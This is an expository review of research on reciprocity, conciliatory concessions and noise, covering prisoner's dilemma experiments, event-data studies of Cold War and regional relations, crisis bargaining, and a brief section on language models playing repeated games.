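In the prisoner's dilemma, a subject who knew the partner's plan would exploit the concessions and begin to cooperate just in time for the partner to start matching her moves. In the perceptual dilemma, she would have no reason to exploit them and would only have to see that her partner is cooperating. The theory therefore predicts the greater success of initiatives in the perceptual dilemma, but that success does not settle whether they gain more than they lose in a prisoner's dilemma.

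The effect of Status Quo is harder to explain by payoffs. If the partner defects in the first round and copies the subject for the next fourteen, a subject who always cooperates earns 27 in either game and one who always defects earns nothing. Subjects still stayed competitive. They may not have realised that the partner would copy them, or they may have been unwilling to risk cooperating first, which was the only way to find out.

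This may also be why matching failed for Plous when it had worked for Pilisuk. A matching partner follows the subject's lead, so the result depends on how subjects begin. In Pilisuk's games, subjects chose how much to disarm, so they could try a small reduction and learn at little risk that the partner would match it. Other differences between the experiments could also explain the results, and nobody has tested the effect of step size by changing it alone.

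The effect of an opening period of cooperation can fade. Suppose a subject cooperates 90% of the time after seeing cooperation and 10% of the time after seeing defection, and her partner switches to exact matching. In the tenth round of matching, she will cooperate with probability 63% if her partner had been cooperating before the switch, and 37% if both had been defecting. Both figures keep moving toward 50%, because her partner also copies the 10% of her moves that differ from the move she last saw.

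The benefit lasts only if the concessions change how the subject responds, and not just what she last saw. If they convince her that her partner is trustworthy and she then returns cooperation 98% of the time, her long-run rate of cooperation rises from 50% to 83%, even though she is no more forgiving than before. A corrected belief could have this effect in a perceptual dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma, a subject who learns that her partner is trustworthy may just conclude that he is easy to exploit.

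### Programmed partners and real ones

A simulated partner lets experimenters repeat the same concessions with every subject, so they can attribute differences in behaviour to the strategy. But this method cannot show whether people would make those concessions themselves. The simulated GRIT partner could not become too afraid to continue, had no voters or generals to satisfy, and had nothing real at stake when a subject exploited a concession. The students also risked little by trusting it, because they were playing a short game for points.

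Subjects will take more chances when they have little to lose but, as in Kydd's model, a concession that gives up little is weak evidence of the motives behind it. Because laboratory stakes are small, the results could exaggerate how readily governments would return a concession and underestimate how much they would learn from a large one.

The experiment by Yoder and Haynes, described earlier, is the most recent close test of whether people can reassure one another, but it lacks two features of GRIT. Players could not send messages, and they had only one round to show their intentions before the final decision. Even the most credible concessions left players quite uncertain about each other. A side using GRIT can say in advance what it will do and has many more rounds to reduce that uncertainty, so these results may understate what a longer initiative could achieve.

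An analysis completed in 1972 drew on several two-person games with mixed motives to study how pairs of people behaved over a longer game, before they settled into stable cooperation or conflict. Pairs who reached a high level of cooperation tended to use a strategy of "cautious trust", which combined cooperative signals with firmness. The players chose this strategy themselves, so the pattern does not prove that it caused their success. People may find it easier to be both friendly and firm with a partner who is already inclined to cooperate.

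## Laboratory tests of reciprocity under noise

Osgood meant his proposal for rivals who misread each other, but the experiments that tested it did not include noise. Other researchers have added noise to laboratory games, mostly to find out whether reciprocity should be strict or generous. Some of these games use a programmed partner, which shows how people respond to a given strategy, while others let people play each other, which shows what strategies they choose.

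### One coin more

Van Lange and colleagues used a game with eleven levels of cooperation. In each round, a participant and a partner each had ten coins and decided how many to give to the other. A coin was worth half a guilder to its owner and a full guilder to the other player.

Participants believed they were playing with another person, but their partner was a program that opened with a gift of six coins. It then gave some participants as many coins as it had just received, and gave others one more, up to the maximum of ten. In the conditions with noise, the computer took two coins off a gift in every sixth round, eight times in 53 rounds. The researchers warned participants that this could happen. A player learned when the computer had reduced her own gift, but not when it had reduced the other player's.

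The table shows the average number of coins participants meant to give and how kindly they judged the partner afterwards (a higher score is kinder). The analysis covers 184 participants.

| Gifts affected by errors | Coins given to matching partner | Coins given to partner who adds one | Impression of matching partner | Impression of partner who adds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
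| Both players' | 5.2 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Participant's only | 5.5 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Partner's only | 4.6 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

Without errors, participants gave no significantly different amounts to a partner who matched their gifts exactly and a partner who added a coin to each reply. With errors, they gave the matching partner much less, but gave the generous partner about as much as they did without errors. The difference between partners was already significant in the third block of six rounds, when only two errors had occurred. After a two-coin cut, two players who match exactly will keep repeating the cut in turn, whereas a partner who adds a coin to each reply makes up for it in two replies.

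The generous partner earned little from this. Averaged over all four conditions, it made 7.97 guilders per round and the matching partner 7.86, which is not a significant difference. Participants received nearly all of the gain. Based on a rough estimate from the average gifts, the generous partner earned about 0.6 guilders per round less than the matching partner without errors and about 0.3 more with errors.

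An earlier experiment by the same researchers gave a weaker result. Players had four coins instead of ten, and some errors made gifts larger. Noise again reduced cooperation only with the matching partner, but participants in the noisy game did not give significantly more to the generous partner than to the matching one. Van Lange and colleagues suggest that errors in the recipient's favor may reduce the need for generosity.

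### Parcels, roadblocks and trust

Klapwijk and Van Lange (2009), in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations*, asked whether generosity works by building trust. Participants and a programmed partner took turns delivering each other's parcels across a virtual city. For every second on the road, the player making the delivery earned €0.60 and the parcel's owner lost €1.40, so driving quickly was the cooperative choice. The money was notional, but higher earnings improved a participant's chances in a raffle. The noise came from roadblocks that delayed the partner by seven seconds. Participants knew that roadblocks might occur, but saw only how long the partner took.

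In the first study, 204 people played eight rounds, and the researchers measured cooperation as the seconds left, out of 25, when a participant delivered the parcel. With a partner who matched their times, participants had 13.6 seconds left without roadblocks, 11.7 when roadblocks delayed two of the partner's deliveries, and 9.4 when they delayed four. With a partner who always aimed to deliver in nine seconds, the figures were 12.8, 13.8 and 10.3, and the roadblocks had no significant effect.

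Participants thus treated a partner who always cooperated about as well as one who matched their choices. But the partner who always cooperated earned less, roughly €23 per round compared with €26 for the matching partner, judging by the average times without roadblocks.

The second study compared three partners. One matched the time of the participant's last delivery, a generous one was four seconds faster and the third was four seconds slower. In the noisy condition, roadblocks delayed three of the partner's nine deliveries. The 122 participants rated their trust in the partner on a scale from 1 to 7. Noise lowered trust in the matching partner from 4.2 to 3.2, but trust in the generous partner fell only from 4.3 to 4.2.

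Noise also made participants agree more strongly that the matching partner was trying to earn more than they did. Their agreement rose from 2.8 to 5.2 on the same scale, compared with a rise from 2.7 to only 3.1 for the generous partner. Apart from the roadblocks, the matching partner had only copied them, and they knew that roadblocks could cause delays.

The effect on behaviour was less clear. Averaged over all nine rounds, noise did not reduce cooperation significantly more with the matching partner than with the generous one. The difference appeared only in how cooperation changed during the game. Under noise, it rose over the game with the generous partner but fell with the matching partner between the first three rounds and the next three, though this drop was only marginally significant.

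Klapwijk and Van Lange argue that generosity builds trust, which makes people less likely to see an accidental delay as deliberate. Participants who trusted their partner more cooperated more, with a correlation of 0.19 in the first study and 0.43 in the second. But the researchers measured trust only after the game, so some participants may have trusted their partner because the game had gone well. Van Lange and colleagues point out that earlier computer simulations, which involve no trust, had found similar benefits of generosity. Generosity can therefore repair errors without trust, though trust may add to the effect.

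Neither study included a matching partner that made up for its own errors. The matching programs copied the participant's previous move, even if the participant was retaliating for a program's error. A contrite partner would have kept cooperating after the retaliation, and might have kept people's trust without being generous all the time.

### What people do after a defection

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play a noisy prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory at Harvard. Each game continued after every round with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average, and subjects then met a new partner. In the main treatments, each move had a 1/8 chance of being switched to its opposite. Subjects learned when their own move had been switched, but they saw only the other player's final move, not the intended one.

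The researchers used a donation game in which the benefit b was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost c. By the formula given earlier, tit-for-tat deters defection here only if b/c is above 1/(7/8 × 3/4), or about 1.52. A ratio of 1.5 is slightly too low, and Fudenberg and colleagues confirm that always defecting is the only equilibrium at that ratio. At the higher ratios, cooperation can also be an equilibrium.

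They measured two habits that people often confuse, leniency and forgiveness. Leniency is not answering the first defection, which they measured by how often a subject kept cooperating when the partner defected for the first time after both had been cooperating. Forgiveness is returning to cooperation after punishing. To measure it, they took subjects who had started out cooperating, faced a defection and then defected too, and counted how often they went back to cooperating in the next round. The figures below come from the last four games of each session.

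| b/c | Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

People were much more patient when a defection could be an accident. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, an error rate of 1/16 raised leniency from 42% to 77%, and subjects cooperated about as much as they did without errors. Many wrote afterwards that they had given the other player the benefit of the doubt. At an error rate of 1/8, cooperation fell to 59%, so patience did not make up for errors that frequent.

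Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 as part of a project on whether economics results can be replicated. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as successful, meaning that it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. This supports the effect tested in the replication, but not necessarily the finer estimates of which strategies people used.

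### Working out the strategies

A subject's moves don't fully reveal her strategy. For example, if both players cooperate throughout, nobody can tell whether either would have retaliated. Noise makes strategies easier to identify, because it produces defections for players to react to.

Fudenberg and colleagues drew up a list of twenty strategies, based on theory and on what subjects said they had done. They assumed that each subject followed one strategy but sometimes chose the wrong move. They calculated how probable each subject's choices would be under each strategy, then looked for the mix of strategies that made everyone's choices most probable. In tests on simulated players whose strategies were known, the estimated shares were close to the true ones, although the method could miss strategies used by fewer than 5% of players.

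Real people may not follow fixed rules. Cooper and Kagel studied repeated games without noise in which some players were two-person teams, and used the teams' discussions to find out why they chose their moves. The strategies the teams discussed differed from those estimated with the same statistical method, because the teams improvised. The estimates are probably best read as descriptions of how people behaved rather than of plans they had in mind.

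Most cooperative subjects seem to have counted defections before retaliating. At b/c = 4, an estimated 20% played tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and only 7% played tit-for-tat. Others waited for two defections and then punished twice, or waited for three and then stopped cooperating for good. Generous tit-for-tat, which forgives at random, can produce similar behavior, but further analysis suggested that most of the leniency was not random. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift in the main treatments, even where it is an equilibrium.

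A short calculation shows why it makes sense to wait for a second defection. Suppose that 77% of players always mean to cooperate and the other 23% always mean to defect, which is roughly how the estimates for b/c = 4 divide between cooperative and uncooperative strategies. With an error rate of 1/8, each cooperation that Ben sees multiplies the odds that Ann is a cooperator by seven, and each defection divides them by seven. If she cooperates and then defects, the two cancel out and he still puts the chance at 77%. If she defects again, his estimate drops to 32%. A longer record of cooperation would justify more patience, but a defection in the first round would be enough to lower his estimate to 32%.

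### Which strategies paid

Fudenberg and colleagues then simulated how many points per game each strategy would earn against the mixture of strategies their subjects used. The table gives the results for five strategies at an error rate of 1/8.

| Strategy | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 | b/c = 2.5 | b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
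| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| Always cooperate | −1.3 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 28.1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.7 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 25.4 |

Always defecting earned the most at b/c = 1.5. At each of the three higher ratios, the most profitable strategy that subjects used was a lenient one. The subjects' actual earnings followed a similar pattern. Those who seemed to always defect earned more than the others at 1.5, about the same at 2, and clearly less at 2.5 and 4.

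However, tit-for-tat earned only 2% less than tit-for-two-tats at b/c = 4, and almost exactly the same at b/c = 2 and 2.5. In theory, two tit-for-tat players cannot recover from errors, but tit-for-tat players in this group mostly met lenient partners, who ended cycles of retaliation. The games were also short, so these cycles had less time to reduce earnings. The experiment is therefore good evidence against always defecting when cooperation is valuable, but weak evidence for replacing tit-for-tat with a more lenient strategy.

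Lenient players were also open to exploitation. At b/c = 4, a player could have earned 0.2% more than tit-for-two-tats by defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats. Nobody seems to have done so. The gain was small, and Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that this strategy may not fit people's intuitions about cooperation. People with more practice or more at stake might find it.

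### People who always defect

At b/c = 4 and an error rate of 1/8, an estimated 23% of subjects used the strategy of always defecting, although it earned almost 30% less than tit-for-two-tats. Some hardly ever tried cooperating, so they couldn't find out that others would cooperate in return. Noise makes this harder to learn, because a single cooperative reply may be an accident. When the error rate was 1/16, the estimated share of subjects who used this strategy was only 5%.

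In *Individual versus group choices of repeated game strategies*, Cason and Mui (2019) had individuals and groups choose from a long list of strategies for a noisy repeated prisoner's dilemma. Groups chose forgiving strategies and tit-for-tat more often than individuals did, which is mildly encouraging for relations between governments or companies, where groups make most decisions. But always defecting was the most popular choice for both groups and individuals.

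This conflicts less with the Harvard results than it seems to. At b/c = 4, always defecting was the most common single strategy there too, with 23% against 20% for tit-for-two-tats, even though about three quarters of subjects used some cooperative strategy. This was because cooperative players were spread across many strategies, while committed defectors had only one obvious choice. Still, anyone who makes a concession to a stranger in a noisy game has a substantial chance of meeting someone who will not respond.

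*It's Payback Time* (Bigoni et al., 2022) reanalysed the Harvard data and questioned how the original study had classified reciprocity. It added a strategy called Payback, which resembles tit-for-tat but returns to cooperation once the injured player has had a turn at defecting. Unlike tit-for-tat, Payback can be an equilibrium in these games. It accounted for most of the behaviour that Fudenberg and colleagues had attributed to tit-for-tat. Some people who seemed to be retaliating strictly may therefore have been getting even before cooperating again, much as contrite players do. This supports a limited punishment that both sides understand over letting the first defection pass.

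### Seeing what the other side meant

If people are lenient because they can't tell accidental moves from intended ones, they should need less leniency when they can see what the other player intended. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested this with the same game and an error rate of 1/8. After each round, subjects saw the other player's intended move as well as the actual one. The table compares cooperation in this version with two others.

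| b/c | Intentions hidden | Intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Showing players each other's intentions restored cooperation to about the level of a game without errors. It helped most at b/c = 1.5, where theory predicts a large change. A player who responds to intentions no longer retaliates against accidents or rewards them, so noise doesn't weaken the link between what Ann chooses and how Ben responds. Tit-for-tat based on intentions deters defection when b/c is above 8/7, or about 1.14, rather than above 1.52.

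When the intended and actual moves differed, subjects' next move matched the intention 82% of the time. They also used simpler strategies. At b/c = 4, leniency fell from 66% to 55% while cooperation rose, which suggests that much of the leniency in the original experiment was an attempt to allow for accidents. The comparison is weaker because the data on hidden intentions came from the earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign subjects to the two versions.

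A minority still cared about the outcome. At b/c = 1.5, an estimated 15% of subjects counted an accidental defection against a partner who had meant to cooperate. At b/c = 4, an estimated 19% let an attempted defection pass if it had turned into cooperation by accident. Proof that a harmful act was unintended may therefore not satisfy everyone, especially when the relationship is worth little to them.

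In these games, the computer revealed players' intentions, so nobody could fake them. Outside the laboratory, players usually have to rely on what the other side claims. Arechar, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2017), in *"I'm just a soul whose intentions are good"*, let players in a noisy repeated game send a message stating their intended move. Most players told the truth, although lying carried no direct penalty. Messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high but reduced it when those returns were low.

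A message helps less the more often deliberate defectors lie. Suppose Ann means to cooperate 70% of the time and the error rate is 1/8. If Ben sees her defect, the chance that it was an accident is 0.0875/(0.0875 + 0.2625), or 25%. Now suppose she also says she meant to cooperate, which she always does after an accident. If she also says this after one in three deliberate defections, the chance of an accident rises to 50%. If she says it after every deliberate defection, the chance stays at 25%.

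People who gain from continued cooperation have a reason to keep their messages believable. When they have little to gain, they lose less by making a false excuse, so even an honest explanation is less convincing. The same problem arises when an initiator relies on an announcement to show that a botched concession was an accident.

### Noise in payoffs and in what players see

Noise can also affect payoffs, as in an experiment by Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) that Rand and colleagues describe. Players saw each other's moves correctly, but chance helped determine what they earned. They responded more to the other side's last move than to their luck, but luck still mattered. In repeated games with a known end, they also learned to cooperate more slowly than players whose payoffs didn't depend on chance. In their own games, which had no fixed last round, Rand and colleagues found no such delay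 when intentions were visible. A bad result can apparently discourage people even when they know the other side did nothing wrong, though perhaps not in every kind of game.

The experiments with coins, parcels and switched moves mostly tested misimplementation. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) also tested misperception, in a version where each player received a private and sometimes mistaken signal of the other's move. Subjects still cooperated, and they used more lenient and more complex strategies than subjects who saw every move correctly. In theory, private signals make cooperation harder to sustain, but they did not prevent it here, at least between students with no history of conflict.

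### Concessions during a lock-in

None of these experiments locked people into a long run of defection, kept the noise going, and then had one side begin a series of unprompted concessions. They show how to protect cooperation from errors, but provide much less evidence about how to restore it after such a run.

The partner who adds one coin comes fairly close to making unprompted concessions, since it gives one coin each time a participant gives nothing. But it opened with six coins, and giving fell close to zero in few games. On average, the computer's two-coin cuts had some effect in more than seven of the eight planned rounds, which was possible only when the affected player had meant to give something. The partner was therefore mostly keeping a working relationship from getting worse.

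The Harvard measure of forgiveness counts subjects who resumed cooperating first, while the other side was still defecting, together with subjects who resumed after the other side had already done so. Because Fudenberg and colleagues report one figure for both, it cannot show how often people took the first step or whether doing so benefited them.

The best evidence that people make unprompted concessions comes from games without noise. Cooper and Kagel found that cooperation increased mainly because teams cooperated unilaterally in the hope of persuading their opponents to do the same. In a noisy game, the opponent might mistake a single concession for an accident, because with an error rate of 1/8, a player who always means to defect will still appear to cooperate in one round out of eight on average. The chance that this player will appear to cooperate in both of two consecutive rounds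 is only 1 in 64.

A direct test would start pairs in mutual defection and then compare three kinds of partner: one who makes several announced concessions, one who copies the other player's last move, and one who forgives defections at random. It would need to vary the error rate and record how much each partner earns and how much cooperation each gets in return.

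## Evidence from relations between states

Rival governments have often been stuck in mutual defection, and some have tried to escape it by making concessions. Their history is a poor substitute for an experiment, because nobody assigned them their strategies or controlled how often they misread each other. But the stakes were real, and political scientists have long used statistics to look for reciprocity in how these governments treated each other.

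### Turning news into data

Most of these studies use event data, lists of who did what to whom and when. People or computer programs read news reports and sort each act into a category such as protest, promise or attack. Researchers then score each category. On a scale that the political scientist Joshua Goldstein published in 1992, a military attack scores −10 and a grant of military aid scores a little over +8. Researchers add up the scores for each month to get one series for how the United States treated the Soviet Union and another for how the Soviet Union treated the United States.

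The next step is to test whether one side's acts follow the other's. In a simple version, American behaviour in a given month is

U = a + m × (U in the previous month) + r × (S in the previous month) + chance,

where U is the friendliness of American acts toward the Soviet Union and S is the friendliness of Soviet acts toward the United States. The number m measures inertia, the tendency of a government to keep doing what it did before. The number r measures reciprocity, much as responsiveness does in the games. If r is positive, the United States answers in kind. If r is negative, it responds inversely, becoming friendlier under pressure and more hostile after a kindness. An initiative appears as a friendly act that the past doesn't predict, or as a lasting rise in a.

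Suppose m is 0.6 and r is 0.2 for both sides, and the United States makes a single concession worth 10 points. The table shows how much friendlier each side is than it would have been without the concession.

| Month | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The Soviet response never exceeds 2.4 points in a month, but it eventually adds up to about 17, so a small r can still mean a good deal of reciprocity. The effect of a single concession fades, but if the United States adds one point of friendliness every month, Soviet behaviour settles 1.7 points higher. With yearly totals, a researcher could not tell which government had moved first, because both would look friendlier in the same year.

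### The United States, the Soviet Union and China

Early results were inconsistent. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, list thirteen studies of relations between the superpowers, some of which also covered China. Four found general reciprocity, five found it only among some of the states, and four found none.

*Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1990) covers relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. Goldstein and Freeman included China throughout because a Soviet act toward the United States might be a response to something China had done. They found inertia and reciprocity in the policies of all three countries. None of the three responded inversely, so hostility did not generally make any of them more cooperative. But as the United States improved its relations with both of the others, the Soviet Union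 and China became more hostile to each other. A concession to one rival can apparently provoke another, which two-player games leave out.

The United States reciprocated consistently at first and less consistently later, while the Soviet Union became more consistent. Goldstein and Freeman concluded that cooperation had grown by "two steps forward, one step back", and that the great powers would not return to major hostility. That forecast now looks too hopeful, given later relations with Russia and China.

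Goldstein later found that the United States and China responded only weakly to each other's actions and largely continued their own past behavior. In his formal model, retaliating in part deterred hostility almost as well as retaliating in full, provided that governments cared enough about the future. The donation game gives a similar result. In a long game, cooperation is worthwhile if the other player's responsiveness is above c/b, where c is what the giver loses and b is what the recipient gains.

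In 1990, Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward reached a different conclusion about the same three countries. They doubted that slow-moving foreign ministries adjusted policy from month to month, and found none of the short-term reciprocity that earlier studies had reported. Past behaviour explained more. As Crescenzi and colleagues describe the results, each relationship had a normal level of conflict and cooperation. A crisis could push the two sides away from it, but they gradually returned, and over the years their behaviour drifted in the same direction. If this is right, a government that wants to improve a relationship has to shift the normal level, which calls for something closer to Osgood's long series of steps than to one gesture.

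*Reciprocity and Norms in U.S.-Soviet Foreign Policy* (Ward and Rajmaira, 1992), a follow-up study of events from 1948 through 1988, allowed inertia and reciprocity to change over time and estimated the tendencies of successive leaders separately. It found that cooperation had increased and hostility had levelled off since 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The timing is consistent with successful initiatives, but a change in both governments' aims could have produced the same pattern.

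Governments also let some hostile acts pass, much as players do in noisy laboratory games. Lebovic (2003), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, estimated how much conflict each superpower would tolerate before it became likely to retaliate. The United States tolerated more than the Soviet Union, and both tolerated more after earlier cooperation. But the two were seldom at their most tolerant at the same time, so one was often patient when the other was not.

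### Regional conflicts

Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997), in *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*, studied the war in Bosnia from 1992 to 1995 to find out whether the parties reciprocated or responded inversely, like a bully who backs down only under pressure. They used a computer program to code the events and totaled them by week, which suits a war better than totaling them by month or year.

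There is some evidence that Serb forces treated the outside powers, including the UN and NATO, better or worse according to how those powers treated them. The outside powers also became more hostile to Serb forces after Serb attacks on Bosnia. This pressure worked differently from pressure between the superpowers because a third party was punishing attacks on someone else. It might therefore have succeeded in protecting Bosnians even if Serb forces responded with hostility toward the outside powers.

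*Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) analysed twelve pairs of parties in two periods, 1979–90 and 1991–95. It found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs with a sustained conflict, but reciprocity was not enough to increase cooperation in the long run. Two sides that reliably return hostility can do so for decades without making peace, just as two tit-for-tat players can keep defecting against each other.

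Rajmaira's 1997 study of India and Pakistan again found that long memories mattered more than immediate replies. It suggested that the two countries might do better to start cooperating on less important matters and let cooperation spread from there, which is close to Osgood's advice to start small.

*Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* (2018) uses newer data on far more countries, taken from daily events in the worldwide database ICEWS. Its method comes from the study of dynamical systems. If one country influences another, the second country's behaviour should contain traces of the first's, so a researcher can try to reconstruct the first country's behaviour from the second's. The method does not assume a fixed response like r, and the paper uses it to distinguish pairs of countries that influence each other from pairs in which influence runs mainly one way. Mutual influence alone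 would not prove that either side answers in kind, because two sides that respond inversely also influence each other.

### Bargaining in crises

Event data on whole relationships mix routine diplomacy with crises. The political scientist Russell Leng concentrated on crises. His data set, *Behavioral Correlates of War, 1816-1979*, records how each side in 45 of them tried to influence the other and how the other responded (Leng, 2006).

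Leng and Wheeler (1979), in *Influence Strategies, Success, and War*, compared twenty disputes and classified each side's strategy as bullying, appeasing, reciprocating or trial and error. Reciprocating was the most effective way to avoid a diplomatic defeat without going to war, especially against a bully. They thought this was partly because a government that answers in kind lets the other side back down without seeming to surrender. The sample was small, with only forty cases (two sides in each dispute) divided among four strategies, but Leng (1993), in *Reciprocating Influence Strategies*, again found reciprocating the most successful in a larger sample.

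In *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining*, Leng (1993) also compared the reciprocating strategies that worked with those that didn't. Success was related to holding back cooperative initiatives until after a show of resolve, combining carrots with sticks, and stating intentions openly. The first of these findings limits the case for making the first concession, because during a military crisis the other side may attribute an early concession to fear and so learn little about whether the government making it is trustworthy.

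The strategy may have succeeded partly because of which states used it. Leng found that the states most likely to reciprocate were democracies defending the status quo, or benefiting from a recent change to it. They could succeed just by keeping what they had, which is often easier than forcing a rival to give something up.

States in Leng's crises also returned coercion more reliably than cooperation, a bias that makes the effects of noise worse. If both sides return 70% of cooperative acts and 90% of hostile ones, then p is 0.7 and q is 0.1 in the formula for two players with the same p and q, and they cooperate in only a quarter of rounds. With the rates reversed, they would cooperate in three quarters.

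*Flexibility and Firmness in Crisis Bargaining* (2021), a study of crises from 1918 to 2015, supports combining firmness with flexibility. It finds that unbending firmness is unlikely to make an opponent yield, and that war is most likely when both sides choose it. Paul Huth similarly recommended in 1988 that a defender stand firm against demands but compromise when the other side does. He warned that matching military escalation works less well when the other side tends to exaggerate provocations. Such an opponent can mistake even a measured reply for a new attack.

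### Reciprocity with occasional initiatives

The sociologist Martin Patchen (1987) reviewed the experiments, computer simulations and studies of states in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*. He concludes that a policy of general reciprocity is usually effective if a government also uses unilateral initiatives to break out of lock-ins. The government reciprocates most of the time and makes a concession in the one situation that reciprocity cannot escape. The two approaches are therefore less opposed than the debate between followers of tit-for-tat and of GRIT suggests.

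According to Patchen, the success of this combination depends partly on how a government makes threats. In *When Does Threat Work in Relations Between Nations?* (Patchen, 1987), he advises against threats that signal hostile intent or unlimited demands. Leng's results suggest that the government should also have shown the other side some firmness already. Both sides must also prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. George Downs and colleagues pointed out in 1985 that some arms races do not meet this condition, for example when domestic pressure makes a government want the weapons whatever its rival does. A concession cannot end such a race, though linking it to another issue might change what the governments want.

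To follow Patchen's advice, a government must therefore tell a lock-in from an arms race that its rival prefers, even though the rival arms in both cases. Not all the laboratory evidence supports the advice either. In a 1971 experiment by Wilson, strict tit-for-tat drew more cooperation than two versions that stopped retaliating after two or three rounds. Most of the research on noise came after Patchen's review, so the review gives little guidance on how often a government should suspect that a lock-in began by mistake.

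### The Korean airliner

Van Lange and colleagues cited the shooting down of a South Korean airliner as an example of harmful noise. On 1 September 1983, a navigation error took the airliner into Soviet airspace on its way to Seoul. The crew did not know they were off course. The Soviet side mistook the aircraft for a spy plane, and a Soviet fighter shot it down.

Contrition could not have repaired the quarrel, because neither superpower had made the first mistake and neither accepted blame for what followed. American leaders called the attack a deliberate massacre, while Soviet leaders called the flight a deliberate provocation. New York and New Jersey then refused to let the Soviet foreign minister's plane land, and he cancelled his visit to the United Nations. Each government could see its own part as a justified response.

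*Don't Look Back in Anger* describes how, when two sides disagree about who wronged whom, each thinks the other owes it an apology, and a compromise seems to let aggression go unpunished. Similarly, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane thought that détente, the easing of Soviet–American tension in the 1970s, collapsed partly because each side concluded that the other was taking advantage of its restraint.

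Retaliation over the airliner did not spread to every issue. The United States continued the missile talks in Geneva, which lasted until November, when the Soviet delegation left over the arrival of new American missiles in Europe. Governments deal with each other on many issues at once, so they can retaliate on one while cooperating on another. A player in a prisoner's dilemma has only one move per round and cannot limit its retaliation in this way.

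### Gaps in the record

An event coder would record the shooting down of the airliner as an attack, and would do the same if the Soviet pilot had known that the plane was full of civilians. Because event data do not include intentions, a researcher usually cannot use them to tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one, or to measure how often governments misread each other. The data are therefore much better evidence on whether states reciprocate than on how they should allow for noise.

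Leaders also choose when to make concessions. The cases usually cited in favour of initiatives are John F. Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 and Gorbachev's test moratorium and troop cuts in the 1980s. Suppose initiatives succeed 60% of the time when the other side is receptive and 20% when it isn't, and leaders make 80% of them when it is receptive. The historical success rate will be 52%, but a government facing an unreceptive rival has a 20% chance of success. Initiatives that leaders considered and dropped do not appear in the data.

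Apparent reciprocity can have other causes. Two governments may both become more hostile because of a war elsewhere or public opinion at home. Brandt, Colaresi and Freeman (2008), in *The Dynamics of Reciprocity, Accountability, and Credibility*, tried to account for public opinion by adding it to event data on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Scoring all acts on one scale can also mislead, because an attack and a large grant of aid in the same month can cancel out and make the month look quiet.

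The news reports behind the data contain errors. Random coding errors usually make reciprocity look weaker than it is. In the simplest case, if a quarter of the variation in recorded Soviet acts is error, a true r of 0.2 will appear as 0.15. Secrecy can be more misleading. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Anyone who coded the crisis from newspapers at the time would have recorded a Soviet retreat in response to American firmness and missed the concession that helped bring it about.

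## AI systems as players: game experiments and recorded misreadings

Researchers can put a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, into the same game as often as they like, whereas they can't rerun the Cold War with a different American strategy. Many models also write out some reasoning before they act, which gives researchers some evidence of why a model defected. Event data on governments lack this kind of evidence.

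### Forgiving a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. One program defected in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after that defection.

These games had no errors, but in one version the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player could sometimes make mistakes. GPT-4 then went back to cooperating in round 3. The Harvard students had also become more lenient, but because of real errors.

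This is weak evidence about forgiveness, because GPT-4 was told how many rounds there would be and could earn the most by always defecting. When the researchers told it exactly what the program would do, it defected in all ten rounds. So when it refused to forgive earlier, it may have been exploiting a partner that never retaliated. The sentence about mistakes may also have hinted that forgiveness was the expected answer.

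Hiding the length of the game avoids the first problem. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model plays thirty rounds but is told only that another round is likely. The paper cites earlier experiments in which trust was hard to restore after a betrayal, both for people and for language models.

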